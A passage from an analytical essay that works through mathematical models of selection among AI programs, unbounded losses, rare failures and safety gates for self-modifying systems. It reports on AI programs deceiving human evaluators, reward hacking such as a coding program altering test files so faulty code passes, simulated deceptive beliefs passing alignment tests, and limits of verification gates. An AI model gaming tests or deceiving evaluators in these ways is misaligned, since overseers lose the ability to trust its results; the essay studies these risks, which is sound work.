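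Bounded utility always meets the condition, because no values lie beyond *M*. Utility without a floor can also meet it. The notes give a sufficient criterion by Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin, which is satisfied, for instance, if the average squared loss stays below the same finite limit in every generation. Individual losses can then be arbitrarily large, provided the largest are rare enough. The example has no such limit, because the average of *X*ₙ² is *n*² × 1/*n* = *n*, which grows without bound.

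Averages can converge without uniform integrability. In *Errata to "Asymptotic Statistics"* (2021), van der Vaart corrected a theorem on the convergence of averages in his own textbook, replacing "if and only if" with "if", and gave a counterexample with the values −*n*, 0 and *n*. If −*n* and *n* each have probability 1/*n*, the average is always 0, the same as in the limit, because the gains cancel the losses. "If and only if" remains correct for quantities that are never negative. So if we count only the harm that programs do, and not their benefits, and this harm converges to zero in probability, then expected harm goes to zero exactly when the harm is uniformly integrable.

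### How fast losses may grow

Uniform integrability is hard to check directly, but a simpler condition follows from Harris's Lemma 6.5, which limits how fast the remainder can grow in the convergence proof. Harris does not state this condition himself.

Suppose utility has an upper bound but no lower bound, and μ is finite everywhere and continuous at every positive fitness. Let *L*(*t*) be the worst loss in generation *t*, meaning the size of the most negative value of μ among the programs running then. If *L*(*t*) is at most a constant times *r*ᵗ, for some growth factor *r* below 1/(1 − η), expected utility still converges to μ(*f*\*).

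To see why, we can again take *f*\* = 100 and η = 0.1, and set the threshold at 91. The proof of Theorem 7.1 works unchanged for locked programs with a fitness above 91, because μ is continuous on the interval from 91 to 100 and therefore bounded there.

The remainder consists of all unlocked programs and the locked programs with a fitness of 91 or less. By the lemma, its total quantity grows by a factor of at most 91 per generation. Because 100 is the least upper bound of reachable fitness, the process also produces a locked line with a fitness above 99, which grows by a factor of more than 99 per generation. The remainder's share is therefore at most a constant times (91/99)ᵗ, which falls by about 8 percent per generation. If the worst loss grows by 5 percent per generation, the remainder's largest possible contribution is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.919 = 0.965 each generation, so it goes to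 zero.

The argument extends to any growth factor below 1/0.9, or growth of about 11 percent per generation, by moving the threshold down towards 90 and choosing a locked line closer to 100. This is the same limit found earlier for new kinds of failure, but it now also covers locked copies of low-fitness programs.

How fast losses can grow before the condition fails depends strongly on η. When every program makes a locked copy half of the time, the condition holds as long as losses less than double per generation. With η at 10 percent, losses must take more than about 6.6 generations to double. With η at 1 percent, they must take more than about 69 generations, which is about 16 months if a generation lasts a week. With weekly generations, this argument therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who keeps only 1 percent of each program's offspring as locked copies if the potential damage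 doubles every year.

No higher threshold would work for every tree. Suppose each program in a main line has fitness 100, and 10 percent of its offspring are locked copies, 89 percent are the next main-line program and 1 percent are failures. The locked programs soon multiply by about 100 per generation and the main line by 89, so the share of new failures falls by 11 percent per generation. If each generation's failures do 13 percent more damage than the last, their contribution to the expected loss is multiplied by 0.89 × 1.13 = 1.006 each generation and eventually grows without limit. A smaller fraction of failures brings the critical growth rate closer to 11.1 percent.

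In Harris's model, μ depends only on fitness, so later failures can be worse on average only if their fitness is different, which in practice means lower. The logarithm is therefore less dangerous than it looks. For losses measured by log *f* to grow by 11 percent per generation from a starting value of 1, the worst fitness after 100 generations would have to be around *e* to the power of −34,000. Unless fitness falls this implausibly fast, only programs with a fitness of exactly 0 can cause the catastrophe.

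A more plausible reason for growing losses is that later programs are more capable and control more of the world. Average utility would then depend on generation as well as fitness. The calculation for the remainder would still apply, but expected utility would converge only if the average utility of programs near the maximum also converged.

### Harm that selection leaves in place

Selection removes a failing program's descendants but does not undo the harm the program has already done. Ū(*t*) covers only one generation, so a loss in generation 3 has no effect on Ū(4), although a hospital that lost its records may suffer for years. Where harm lasts, its sum over all generations matters more than the limit of Ū(*t*). If the expected loss from failures starts at 1,000 dollars per program and falls by 10 percent per generation, the losses over all generations total 10,000 dollars. But if the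 expected loss falls only as 1,000/*t*, the total grows without bound, even though the loss per generation goes to zero.

But selection multiplies harm from programs at the maximum fitness. The theorem guarantees convergence to μ(*f*\*), whether that value is good or bad. Even rare harm can persist. For example, a one-in-a-million chance per generation that each top-scoring program causes a loss of ten billion dollars would lower μ(*f*\*) by 10,000 dollars. Selection does not reduce this harm, because the programs that will fail have the same score as the others.

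Harris illustrates harm at the maximum with the case described earlier, in which fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators. His Proposition 7.2 shows that, under η-locking, the population averages of both parts converge to their upper limits, provided that programs can approach both limits at once. This follows because average total fitness converges to the sum of the two limits. If average deception kept falling short of its limit by some fixed amount, average usefulness would have to exceed its own limit to make up the difference, which is impossible.

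The proposition needs the assumption that both limits can be reached together. Suppose usefulness can reach 90 and deception 20, but no program can score more than 100 in total, because effort spent on one comes at the expense of the other. A program with 80 points of usefulness and 20 of deception then ties with one that has 90 and 10. Selection on the total score does not favour either program, and the proposition does not determine how much deception remains. Some deception always remains in this example, because an honest program can score at most 90.

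Harris recommends objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges. He acknowledges that they would not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a coding program might alter the test files so that its faulty code passes.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) suggests how much this limit matters. In its simulation, each model had a set of "beliefs". Each belief had a true value to the world and a separate effect on an alignment test, and models that did better on the test contributed more to the next generation. A belief was deceptive if it helped on the test but had negative true value. No human judge took part, so this definition covers reward hacking as well as ordinary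 deception.

In the simplest version, Eicher varied the correlation between test effect and true value from 0 to 1, with 50 runs per setting. Final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, but final true value rose from roughly zero with no correlation to 0.40 with perfect correlation. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told these populations apart. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent of all beliefs to about 35 percent. Stronger selection mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on its final state.

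When Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, with one tenth coming from a deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up about 32 percent of the final population. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the 32 percent includes any belief with a negative value and a positive test effect, and some of these came from a neutral cluster with an average value close to zero. Deception fell significantly, without a loss in test performance, only when the evaluators improved over time, the tests adapted and the models mutated. The beliefs and their values were random numbers, so the percentages are not predictions about real AI systems, but they do support the narrower point that automating a test is not enough if harmful programs can pass it.

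### Whether share is the right weight

Harris allows utility without a lower bound partly to represent a catastrophe caused by a single badly misaligned program. Multiplying that program's utility by its share of the population is an awkward way to do this. If one program does a trillion dollars' worth of damage, the world loses that amount whatever the size of the population, but expected utility per program falls by a billion dollars in a population of a thousand and by only a thousand dollars in a population of a billion.

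Average and total utility differ only by a constant factor when the population size is fixed, but they can lead to different conclusions when the population grows. Suppose the share of failing programs falls by 10 percent per generation while a company runs 20 percent more programs each time. The expected number of failures then grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation. After 100 generations, the share is less than 0.003 percent of its original value, but about 2,200 times as many programs fail. If the damage from each failure stays the same, the average utility per program converges to μ(*f*\*), consistent with the theorem, while the total damage per generation increases without limit.

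The model's unscaled quantities are an extreme example of this. With *f*\* at 100 and η at 0.1, the unlocked programs can multiply by almost 90 per generation and still become a negligible share of the population, because the whole population multiplies by almost 100. Real populations cannot grow like this because computing power is limited. The number of failures depends on how fast that limit rises, so it cannot be determined from the shares alone.

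Adding up each program's expected damage also overstates the loss from a catastrophe that can happen only once. If each of *N* programs independently has probability *s* of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ. With *s* at one in a million, this is about 63 percent for a million programs and 99.995 percent for ten million. If the catastrophe does damage *D*, the expected loss for ten million programs is just under *D*. Adding up the expected damage from each program gives 10*D*, as if the same catastrophe could happen ten times. When *Ns* is far below 1, the two methods nearly agree.

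In this version, the expected loss can never exceed *D*, but it goes to zero only if the expected number of catastrophic programs, *Ns*, does too. If the population grows faster than failures become rare, the expected loss approaches *D* even though the share of failing programs goes to zero. To reproduce this loss with shares as weights, we would have to assign each failing program a loss of about *D*/*s*, which increases without limit as *s* shrinks. Utility with no lower bound in the share-weighted model can therefore represent a finite catastrophe in a growing population.

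The sum also leaves out any extra harm done when programs fail together. Suppose a million copies of one program each have a one-in-a-million chance per generation of losing a million dollars. If they fail independently, about one fails per generation. If they share a flaw that the same rare input triggers, then in one generation out of a million they all fail at once and lose a trillion dollars. The expected loss is a million dollars per generation in both cases. But a hospital whose system is down can send patients to other hospitals only if their systems still work, so a simultaneous failure may do far more harm than the same number of separate failures. Harris notes that the utility of many AI systems running together could depend on complicated interactions, and adopts the sum as a simplification. Shared flaws are a particular concern under η-locking, because the population ends up being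 almost entirely locked copies.

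## A worked numerical example of rare failures

A small tree shows how the share of failures shrinks and the damage grows with each generation. The tree is the main line with 1 percent failures from the calculation of how fast losses may grow, but with every fitness divided by 100, which leaves the shares unchanged. Each unlocked program has fitness 1. Of its offspring, 10 percent are locked copies, 1 percent are failing programs with fitness 0, and 89 percent are the next unlocked program. The convergence theorem applies because the maximum fitness is 1 and η is 10 percent.

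If we start with one unit of the root program, 0.89ᵗ units are unlocked after *t* generations. The locked quantity grows each time by a tenth of the unlocked quantity, so it adds up to

0.1 × (1 + 0.89 + … + 0.89ᵗ⁻¹) = (10/11)(1 − 0.89ᵗ).

Locked and unlocked programs both have fitness 1, and failing programs leave nothing behind. The total in generation *t* + 1 is therefore the sum of the locked and unlocked quantities in generation *t*, which is (10 + 0.89ᵗ)/11. Of this total, 0.01 × 0.89ᵗ consists of new failures. Dividing gives the failing share in generation *t* + 1:

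0.011 × 0.89ᵗ / (1 + 0.1 × 0.89ᵗ).

The denominator starts at 1.1 and is soon almost exactly 1, so after the first few generations the share falls by 11 percent per generation. Mean fitness is 1 minus the failing share, since every other program has fitness 1.

| Generation | Unlocked | Locked | Failing | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 11 | 29.6% | 70.1% | 0.33% | 0.9967 |
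| 51 | 0.29% | 99.7% | 0.0032% | 0.99997 |
| 101 | 0.00085% | 99.999% | 0.00001% | 0.9999999 |

### Three rates of loss

Suppose ordinary programs have a utility of zero, and a failing program in generation 1 causes a loss of one million dollars. The expected loss per program is the share of programs that fail multiplied by the loss from each failure, so it depends on how fast that loss grows.

| Generation | Loss per failure stays fixed | Grows 10% a generation | Grows 20% a generation |
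|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 11 | $3,326 | $8,627 | $20,595 |
| 51 | $32 | $3,805 | $295,000 |
| 101 | $0.10 | $1,317 | $7.9 million |

If the loss per failure is fixed, the expected loss drops below one dollar in generation 81. If the loss per failure grows 10 percent each generation, the expected loss still goes to zero, but it takes about 440 generations to fall below a dollar because each generation multiplies it by 0.89 × 1.10 = 0.979. With 20 percent growth, the factor is 0.89 × 1.20 = 1.068, and the expected loss rises without limit. By generation 101, a single failure costs about 83 trillion dollars. The failing share and the mean fitness are the same in all three cases, so nobody could tell them apart by watching fitness.

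The threshold is the growth rate that exactly cancels the 11 percent decline, a factor of 1/0.89 = 1.1236, or about 12.4 percent per generation. This is slightly above the 11.1 percent limit that holds for every tree with the same η, because here the unlocked line also loses 1 percent of its offspring to failures. At exactly the threshold, the expected loss rises from 10,000 dollars to 11,000 and stays there.

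When the growth rate of losses is close to the threshold, the expected loss in early generations is a poor guide to its limit. If losses grow by 12 percent per generation, the expected loss is about 9,400 dollars in generation 51 and eventually falls toward zero. If they grow by 13 percent, it is about 14,600 dollars in the same generation and eventually grows without bound. A developer who can estimate the growth rate only to within a few percentage points cannot know which of these processes is running.

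Making failures rarer lowers the expected loss at first but does not stop it from diverging. If one offspring in 10,000 fails instead of one in 100, the rest of that 1 percent joins the unlocked line. With losses growing by 20 percent per generation, the expected loss then starts at 100 dollars but is back at 10,000 by generation 61. It also rises faster than before, by 8 percent per generation instead of 6.8, because more programs stay unlocked and able to fail. Locking more offspring does prevent the divergence. If 20 percent of offspring are locked copies and 1 percent still fail, the unlocked line keeps only 79 percent of its size each generation, and 0.79 × 1.20 = 0.948. The expected loss then goes to zero, but fewer programs are left to design anything new.

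### Two utilities without a floor

In Harris's own model, losses can grow only if the failing programs become less and less fit. Suppose the failing programs that appear in generation *n* have a fitness of 1.2⁻ⁿ instead of 0. Those in generation 1 have a fitness of 0.83, so they are hardly failures, while those in generation 101 have a fitness of about 10⁻⁸.

The table shows how much the new failures contribute to expected utility under each of two utility functions, log *f* and −1/*f*, neither of which has a lower bound.

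| Generation | Fitness of new failures | Contribution under log *f* | Contribution under −1/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.0018 | −0.012 |
| 11 | 0.13 | −0.0067 | −0.025 |
| 51 | 0.00009 | −0.0003 | −0.35 |
| 101 | 0.00000001 | −0.000002 | −9.5 |

The table leaves out the descendants of programs with positive fitness, but they don't change either limit. Even if all of them are exact copies, the most persistent line, from generation 1, shrinks to five sixths (about 0.83) of its size each generation, while the flow of new failures shrinks only to 0.89 of its size.

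Under log *f*, each division of fitness by 1.2 lowers utility by 0.18, so the loss from a failure grows in equal steps and reaches only 18.4 in generation 101. The share of failing programs falls by 11 percent each generation, so it eventually shrinks faster than the loss grows. Under −1/*f*, each division by 1.2 makes the loss 20 percent larger, which is the divergent case described earlier. A failing program in generation 101 has a utility of about −99 million. Expected utility goes to 0 under log *f* and to minus infinity under −1/*f*, although the programs, their fitness and their shares are the same.

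The function −1/√*f* also has no lower bound, and it falls much faster than the logarithm as *f* approaches zero. But the loss grows by only 9.5 percent per generation, since √1.2 is about 1.095, and the contribution of the failures still goes to zero. Utilities of the form −1/*f* ᵏ have no lower bound for any positive *k*, but the contribution diverges only when *k* is above about 0.64.

The same combination of growth and decay underlies a much older puzzle, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in a letter of 1713. In its modern form, someone tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* tosses. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. Yet half of all players win only two dollars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's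 *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Bernoulli's original version used a die rolled until a six appears. Each extra roll multiplies the probability by 5/6 and the prize by 2, giving a combined factor of 5/3, which corresponds to the 1.068 above.

In 1738 his cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring the value of money by its logarithm, which makes the coin game worth as much as a guaranteed four dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the diminishing value of money. The logarithm's protection is similarly limited in the worked example, where it fails only if fitness falls at the implausibly fast rates calculated earlier.

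### From shares to numbers of failures

Suppose now that the population always contains 100,000 programs. This is about three times the number of AI agents working inside Anthropic, although those agents, unlike these programs, are not separately designed successors.

The failing shares of all generations sum to 0.095, so the population produces about 9,500 failing programs in total. Around 6,400 of them appear in the first ten generations and 8,500 in the first twenty. The expected number of failures in all generations after generation 100 is less than 0.1. If each failure causes a fixed loss of $1 million, the total expected damage is about $9.5 billion, most of it early, when failures are common enough for people to notice and study.

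Late failures are much harder to find. In generation 51, the failing share is 0.0032 percent. A test of 1,000 programs then has a 3 percent chance of including a failing one, while the whole population has a 96 percent chance of containing at least one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap for language models, which developers typically evaluate on hundreds to thousands of queries before the models process billions a day. The paper calculates the chance of at least one harmful output using the method applied earlier to the one-time catastrophe, except that each query has its own probability. It stresses that a test can miss such failures even when it differs from deployment only in size.

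With a fixed population, failures eventually stop, because only unlocked programs can fail and these disappear. By generation 101, fewer than one of the 100,000 programs is unlocked on average. In almost every history of this population, the actual loss therefore falls to zero and stays there, even if the loss per failure grows by 20 percent. The expected loss still rises, because it includes the few histories in which an unlocked program survives long enough to fail when failures are extremely expensive. In generation 101, the chance of any failure is about 1 percent, but the expected loss across the population is about 790 billion dollars.

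The process is alarming if we judge it by expected utility, even though it almost certainly becomes harmless. Deciding which of these matters more requires an argument about how to value small probabilities, because the arithmetic is consistent with both views.

If the company starts with 100,000 programs and runs 10 percent more each generation, the number of failures per generation still goes to zero, but the total over all time is about 51,600, compared with 9,500 when the population is constant. If growth exceeds 12.4 percent, the number of failures per generation rises. With 20 percent growth, there are 1,000 failing programs in generation 1, about 2,060 in generation 11 and about 29,500 in generation 51. The population has by then grown to 910 million, so the share of programs that fail has fallen from 1 percent to 0.0032 percent.

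Population growth and growth in the loss per failure also combine. If the population grows by 6 percent per generation and the loss per failure by 7 percent, both rates are below 12.4 percent. But 0.89 × 1.06 × 1.07 is about 1.009, so the total expected damage per generation eventually increases without limit. A developer who checks the two rates separately would miss this increase.

### A floor of minus one trillion dollars

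A finite floor keeps the expected loss per program from diverging, but it may take a long time to have much effect. Suppose no program can do more than one trillion dollars of damage, and every failure does exactly that much. The expected loss per program is 10 billion dollars in generation 1, 32 million in generation 51, and still about 96,000 in generation 101. It stays above one dollar until generation 199, which takes almost four years to reach if each generation lasts a week.

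The wait grows with the logarithm of the largest loss the floor allows. The failing share halves about every six generations, so doubling that loss adds about six generations to the wait, and making it a thousand times larger adds 59. A cap on prizes has a similarly strong effect in the coin game. If the prizes stop growing at 2²⁴ dollars, or about 16.8 million, the expected prize falls from infinity to 25 dollars, and each doubling of the cap adds one dollar.

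If the damage starts small and grows towards the floor, the early trend can be misleading. Suppose the loss per failure starts at one million dollars and grows by 20 percent per generation until it reaches one trillion. The expected loss per program then climbs from 10,000 dollars to almost 1.6 million in generation 77, after which it falls by 11 percent per generation. For the first 76 generations, the process is almost indistinguishable from one whose losses have no limit. The theorem about utility with a floor is correct in this case, but a developer who stops the process after a year would have seen only rising expected losses.

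### What invented numbers can settle

The 1 percent failure rate and the 20 percent growth in losses are invented. Biologists often use invented examples of this kind. Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) explain in *Not Just a Theory* that a "proof-of-concept" model can test whether certain assumptions lead to a certain conclusion. Only data can show which assumptions commonly hold in nature.

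A simple model can overturn an accepted argument without any new observations. For a long time, biologists assumed that animals that stay near their birthplace would evolve to help their neighbours, because the neighbours are often relatives. Servedio and colleagues recount how a simple model showed that staying put is not enough by itself, because competition between those relatives exactly cancels the benefit.

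The worked example also refutes two general claims, since a single counterexample is enough even if it is artificial. The divergent case shows that expected utility need not approach the utility of the fittest programs once almost all programs are close to the maximum fitness, and the convergent cases show that catastrophe does not always follow when utility has no lower bound. The example provides no evidence about how often real AI systems fail or whether their failures become more severe over time.

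The safe growth rate also depends heavily on the assumption that locked copies never fail. Suppose one locked copy in a billion turns out to be a failing program. This breaks the locking condition, and the failing share settles at about one in a billion instead of going to zero. Any steady growth in losses, however slow, now makes the expected loss grow without limit, so the safe growth rate drops from 12.4 percent to zero. If losses grow by 10 percent per generation, which was harmless before, the expected loss falls from 10,000 dollars to about 920 dollars around generation 127, then rises to 190,000 dollars by generation 201.

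Until about generation 140, failures from the unlocked line outnumber those from locked copies, so the change would be very hard to detect from the share of the population that fails. Waiting longer would hardly help, because a population of 100,000 with a failure rate of one in a billion produces one failure every 10,000 generations, which is about 190 years at one generation a week.

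## Proofs about risk that accumulates over repeated self-modification

In a population, some programs can fail in every generation while the others carry on. A single AI system that keeps rewriting itself may have no copies to fall back on, so one bad rewrite can end the process. The relevant quantity for such a system is therefore the probability that it never fails.

Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the system fails in round *t*, given that it has not failed before. The probability that it never fails is the product

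(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If every *p*ₜ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the *p*ₜ have a finite sum. The chance of at least one failure in a stretch of rounds is at most the sum of the *p*ₜ over those rounds. If the whole sum is finite, the terms after some round add up to less than 1/2. After that round, the system has more than a 50 percent chance of never failing, and the finitely many earlier rounds multiply this chance by a positive number. Conversely, 1 − *p* is at most *e*⁻ᵖ, so the chance of surviving the first *t* rounds is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the *p*ₜ over those rounds. If the sum grows without limit, this chance goes to zero.

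| Failure probability in round *t* | Survives 100 rounds | Survives 1,000 rounds | Survives 1 million rounds | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.6% | 0.004% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.01/*t* | 94.9% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 0% |
| 0.01/*t*² | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

If the probability of failure in round *t* is 0.01/*t*, the system becomes safer every round but is still certain to fail eventually. However, its chance of survival takes about 7 × 10²⁹ rounds to fall to one half. At one round a week, 1,000 rounds take 19 years, and over that period the chances of survival under 0.01/*t* and 0.01/*t*² differ by only about six percentage points. A permanent guarantee requires the failure probabilities to have a finite sum, but over a human lifetime the size of the early probabilities matters more.

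In the worked example of rare failures, the shares of programs that fail in each generation have a finite sum. Someone who drew one program at random from each generation would have about a 91 percent chance of never drawing a failure.

If the system can survive its failures, the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas give conditions under which it fails finitely or infinitely many times. By the first lemma, if the failure probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many failures happen with probability 1, even if the failures depend on each other. This is because the sum is the expected number of failures, and a number with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1. By the second lemma, if the sum is infinite and the failures are independent, infinitely many happen with probability 1.

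The second Borel–Cantelli lemma fails without independence. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 is drawn uniformly at random at the start, and the system fails in round *t* if the number is below 0.01/*t*. The failure probability in round *t* is then 0.01/*t*, and these probabilities sum to infinity. But with 99 percent probability the number is above 0.01 and the system never fails. The product formula also gives 99 percent, because it uses the probability of failure given survival so far, which is 1 percent in the first round and zero afterwards.

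### A gate with a limited total risk

A developer might try to keep the sum finite by checking every rewrite before it takes effect. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint from March, asks whether such a gate can limit total risk without eventually stopping all progress. In round *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens requires the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that total risk is finite, and the TPRₙ to have an infinite sum, so that the number of accepted improvements is unlimited. A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition but not the second. (Scrivens counts every safe change as an improvement.)

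At one point, the preprint calls a system that meets the first condition "almost surely safe", which is too strong. A finite sum guarantees only a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change. If every proposed change is unsafe and δₙ is 0.9/*n*², the sum is finite, but the chance of never accepting one is only about 5 percent.

A statistical classifier has trouble meeting both conditions because safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose the classifier gives each change a score, and the scores are normally distributed around 0 for unsafe changes and around 1 for safe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. Accepting only 1 percent of unsafe changes requires a threshold of 2.33, which 9.2 percent of safe changes exceed. Accepting only one unsafe change in a million requires a threshold of 4.75, which only about 0.009 percent of safe changes exceed.

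More generally, Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show that TPRₙ is at most *C*δₙ^β, where *C* and β depend on how much the two distributions overlap and β is below 1. If δₙ falls like 1/*n*ᵖ with *p* > 1, and the distributions overlap enough that β > 1/*p*, the bounds on TPRₙ also have a finite sum. In the bell-curve example, *C* = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid constants. If the developer sets δₙ to 0.01/*n*², the expected number of safe changes the classifier accepts over all time is less than 0.5.

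The theorem rules out endless improvement when risk falls rapidly, but it does not cover every finite risk budget. When δₙ falls as slowly as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), total risk is still finite, but the bounds on TPRₙ can have an infinite sum. Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. For normal distributions it does, because its TPRₙ eventually exceeds 1/*n*, which has an infinite sum.

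That way is very slow. Scrivens also calculates the maximum number of changes a classifier can accept in a limited number of rounds. If the δₙ may add up to 1 and every proposed change is safe, the classifier in the example accepts about 9 changes in 100 rounds and 87 in a million rounds. A gate that never accepted an unsafe change and accepted half of the safe ones would accept 500,000 in a million rounds.

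Scrivens shows that such a gate exists by replacing the score with a proof of safety. Suppose engineers have verified that a robot's controller stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle in a list of scenarios. Suppose also that changing its parameters by a distance *d* moves the robot's path by at most 10*d* metres. Any change smaller than 0.2 then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles, so a gate that accepts only those changes has no false acceptances. If a fixed fraction of proposals is that small, the number of accepted changes grows without limit.

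This meets the two conditions, but it limits how far the system can develop. Even after infinitely many changes, every accepted controller lies within 0.2 of the original unless someone verifies a new starting point. The guarantee also covers only the listed scenarios.

Classifiers and verifiers differ less fundamentally than Scrivens suggests, because the distance test also sorts changes into two classes. The theorem doesn't apply to this test because it uses all the parameters, and there are no unsafe changes close to a verified controller that it could mistake for safe ones. Scrivens's classifiers use only a few summary features, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features.

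Scrivens lists several cases that the assumptions exclude. If the features separate safe and unsafe changes perfectly, a classifier can avoid all errors. The theorem also may not apply to parameters that take only discrete values, or to a system that developers restrict to a region they have already verified. For a run of 100 rounds or fewer, a classifier may be good enough. The theorem further assumes that the mix of proposed changes stays the same, which is doubtful for a system that is becoming more capable. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but its argument for general risk schedules uses a bound that grows with the number of rounds, so it proves the result only for schedules that fall fast enough.

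To test the distance rule, Scrivens applied it to 147,456 trainable parameters added to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A change counted as safe if it did not double the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. All 50 random changes inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it, which suggests the rule rejects many safe changes. Scrivens estimated the model's sensitivity from random probes and added a safety factor of five, so the zero error rate depends on that estimate. Judging from the 50 trials alone, the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent.

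### Updates that pass the test and lower the true score

Outside such simple cases, a proof of safety or improvement may be impossible to find. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, one can write a program that runs the gate on the program's own code, then performs better than its predecessor only if the gate rejects it. A gate that decides partly at random also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

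A gate that accepts only updates with a valid proof of improvement never accepts a bad one, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Developers can avoid self-reference by testing a limited number of candidates for a limited time. A program that ran the whole test inside itself to exploit the verdict would exceed the time limit. The gate can then find every improvement among those candidates, though it measures improvement only within the time limit.

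Proposition 2 of the paper shows what can go wrong over many rounds. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves all of them just after the time limit, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. In each round, the next program solves one more task quickly but no longer solves another.

| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Given up | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
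| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the test score. In general, with 2*k* tasks and *k* rounds, the test score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. No program deceives the gate or depends on its decision.

The true score here cannot fall below half its starting value, because giving up on a task loses only one point. The argument would still hold if the programs did harm on the tasks they gave up, as long as the harm came after the time limit. If that harm doubled each round, the test score would rise exactly as before, but the true score would fall without limit as the number of tasks and rounds grew.

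This decline, unlike a rare catastrophe, affects every program in the chain, so a longer test of any one of them reveals it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. They do not establish how fast the true score could fall if the programs adapted to the schedule of these checks.

### Staking everything in each round

A process that maximises an average can also favour lines that almost certainly fail. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and can repeatedly bet any part of her money at even odds, with a 60 percent chance of winning each bet. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth is multiplied by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 per round and reaches about 38 dollars after 20 rounds. But she has only about a 0.004 percent chance of winning all 20 bets and ending with 1,048,576 dollars. Otherwise she ends with nothing.

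Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, instead calculated the fastest rate at which a gambler's capital can grow exponentially. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If she stakes a fraction *x* of her money, the expected change in the logarithm per round is

0.6 ln(1 + *x*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + *x*) equals 0.4/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.2. She should therefore stake 20 percent of what she has in each round.

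| Stake per round | Mean wealth after 20 rounds | Median wealth after 20 rounds | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.49 | $1.35 | 1.5% |
| 20% | $2.19 | $1.50 | 2.0% |
| 50% | $6.73 | $0.51 | −3.3% |
| 100% | $38.34 | $0 | total loss |

A gambler who stakes half of her money each round never loses all of it at once, and her expected wealth grows by 10 percent per round. Yet her wealth approaches zero with probability 1, because the high average comes from increasingly rare runs of luck. If she follows the Kelly rule instead, she still has a 40 percent chance of having less after 20 rounds than she started with.

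Kelly showed that if a gambler receives tips over a noisy line and the odds are fair, the maximum growth rate of her money equals the rate at which the line transmits information. A line that gets 40 percent of yes-or-no messages wrong transmits about 0.029 bits per message. Her money can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2 to the power of 0.029, or about 1.02, per message, which is the 2 percent growth in the table.

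Kelly's gambler maximises a logarithm, and is protected because it has no lower bound. Staking everything risks ending with nothing, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no possible gain can justify it. Harris also used a logarithm in his example of an infinite loss, but selection in his model maximises fitness instead. A utility with no lower bound makes an agent extremely cautious if the agent optimises it, but has no influence on which risks a process takes if the process optimises something else, however large the losses become.

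The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating the Kelly rule as the right one for everybody. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971), he argued that a strategy can almost certainly produce more wealth in the long run and still have a lower expected utility. A gambler who values each dollar equally should stake everything, however many rounds she plays, because 38 dollars is more than 2.19. A gambler whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth should stake only about 10 percent. Long-run growth therefore doesn't determine how much risk a person should accept, and a person who chooses the caution of logarithmic utility does so as a matter of preference.

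Selection can favour either staking everything or Kelly betting, depending on whether the gamblers' bets succeed and fail together. If a million gamblers each stake everything on separate bets, about 37 of them still have money after 20 rounds. Together they hold about 38 million dollars, compared with about 2.2 million for a million Kelly gamblers. But if the gamblers who stake everything all bet on the same events, they almost certainly lose everything at once.

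### Failures that a whole lineage shares

AI systems from the same developer are often exposed to the same failures because they use the same model weights and data centres. Lo and Zhao (2026) model competing lineages of AI instances with such shared failures in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In each generation, a shock such as a faulty update or a power failure hits every instance in a lineage with probability *p*. The lineage then depends on people to restore its instances.

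An "aligned" instance spends a fraction *c* of its resources on serving humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on copying itself. If people restore only the aligned instances and the lineage cannot restore itself, selection favours a lineage in which a fraction *p*/*c* of instances are aligned, up to 100 percent.

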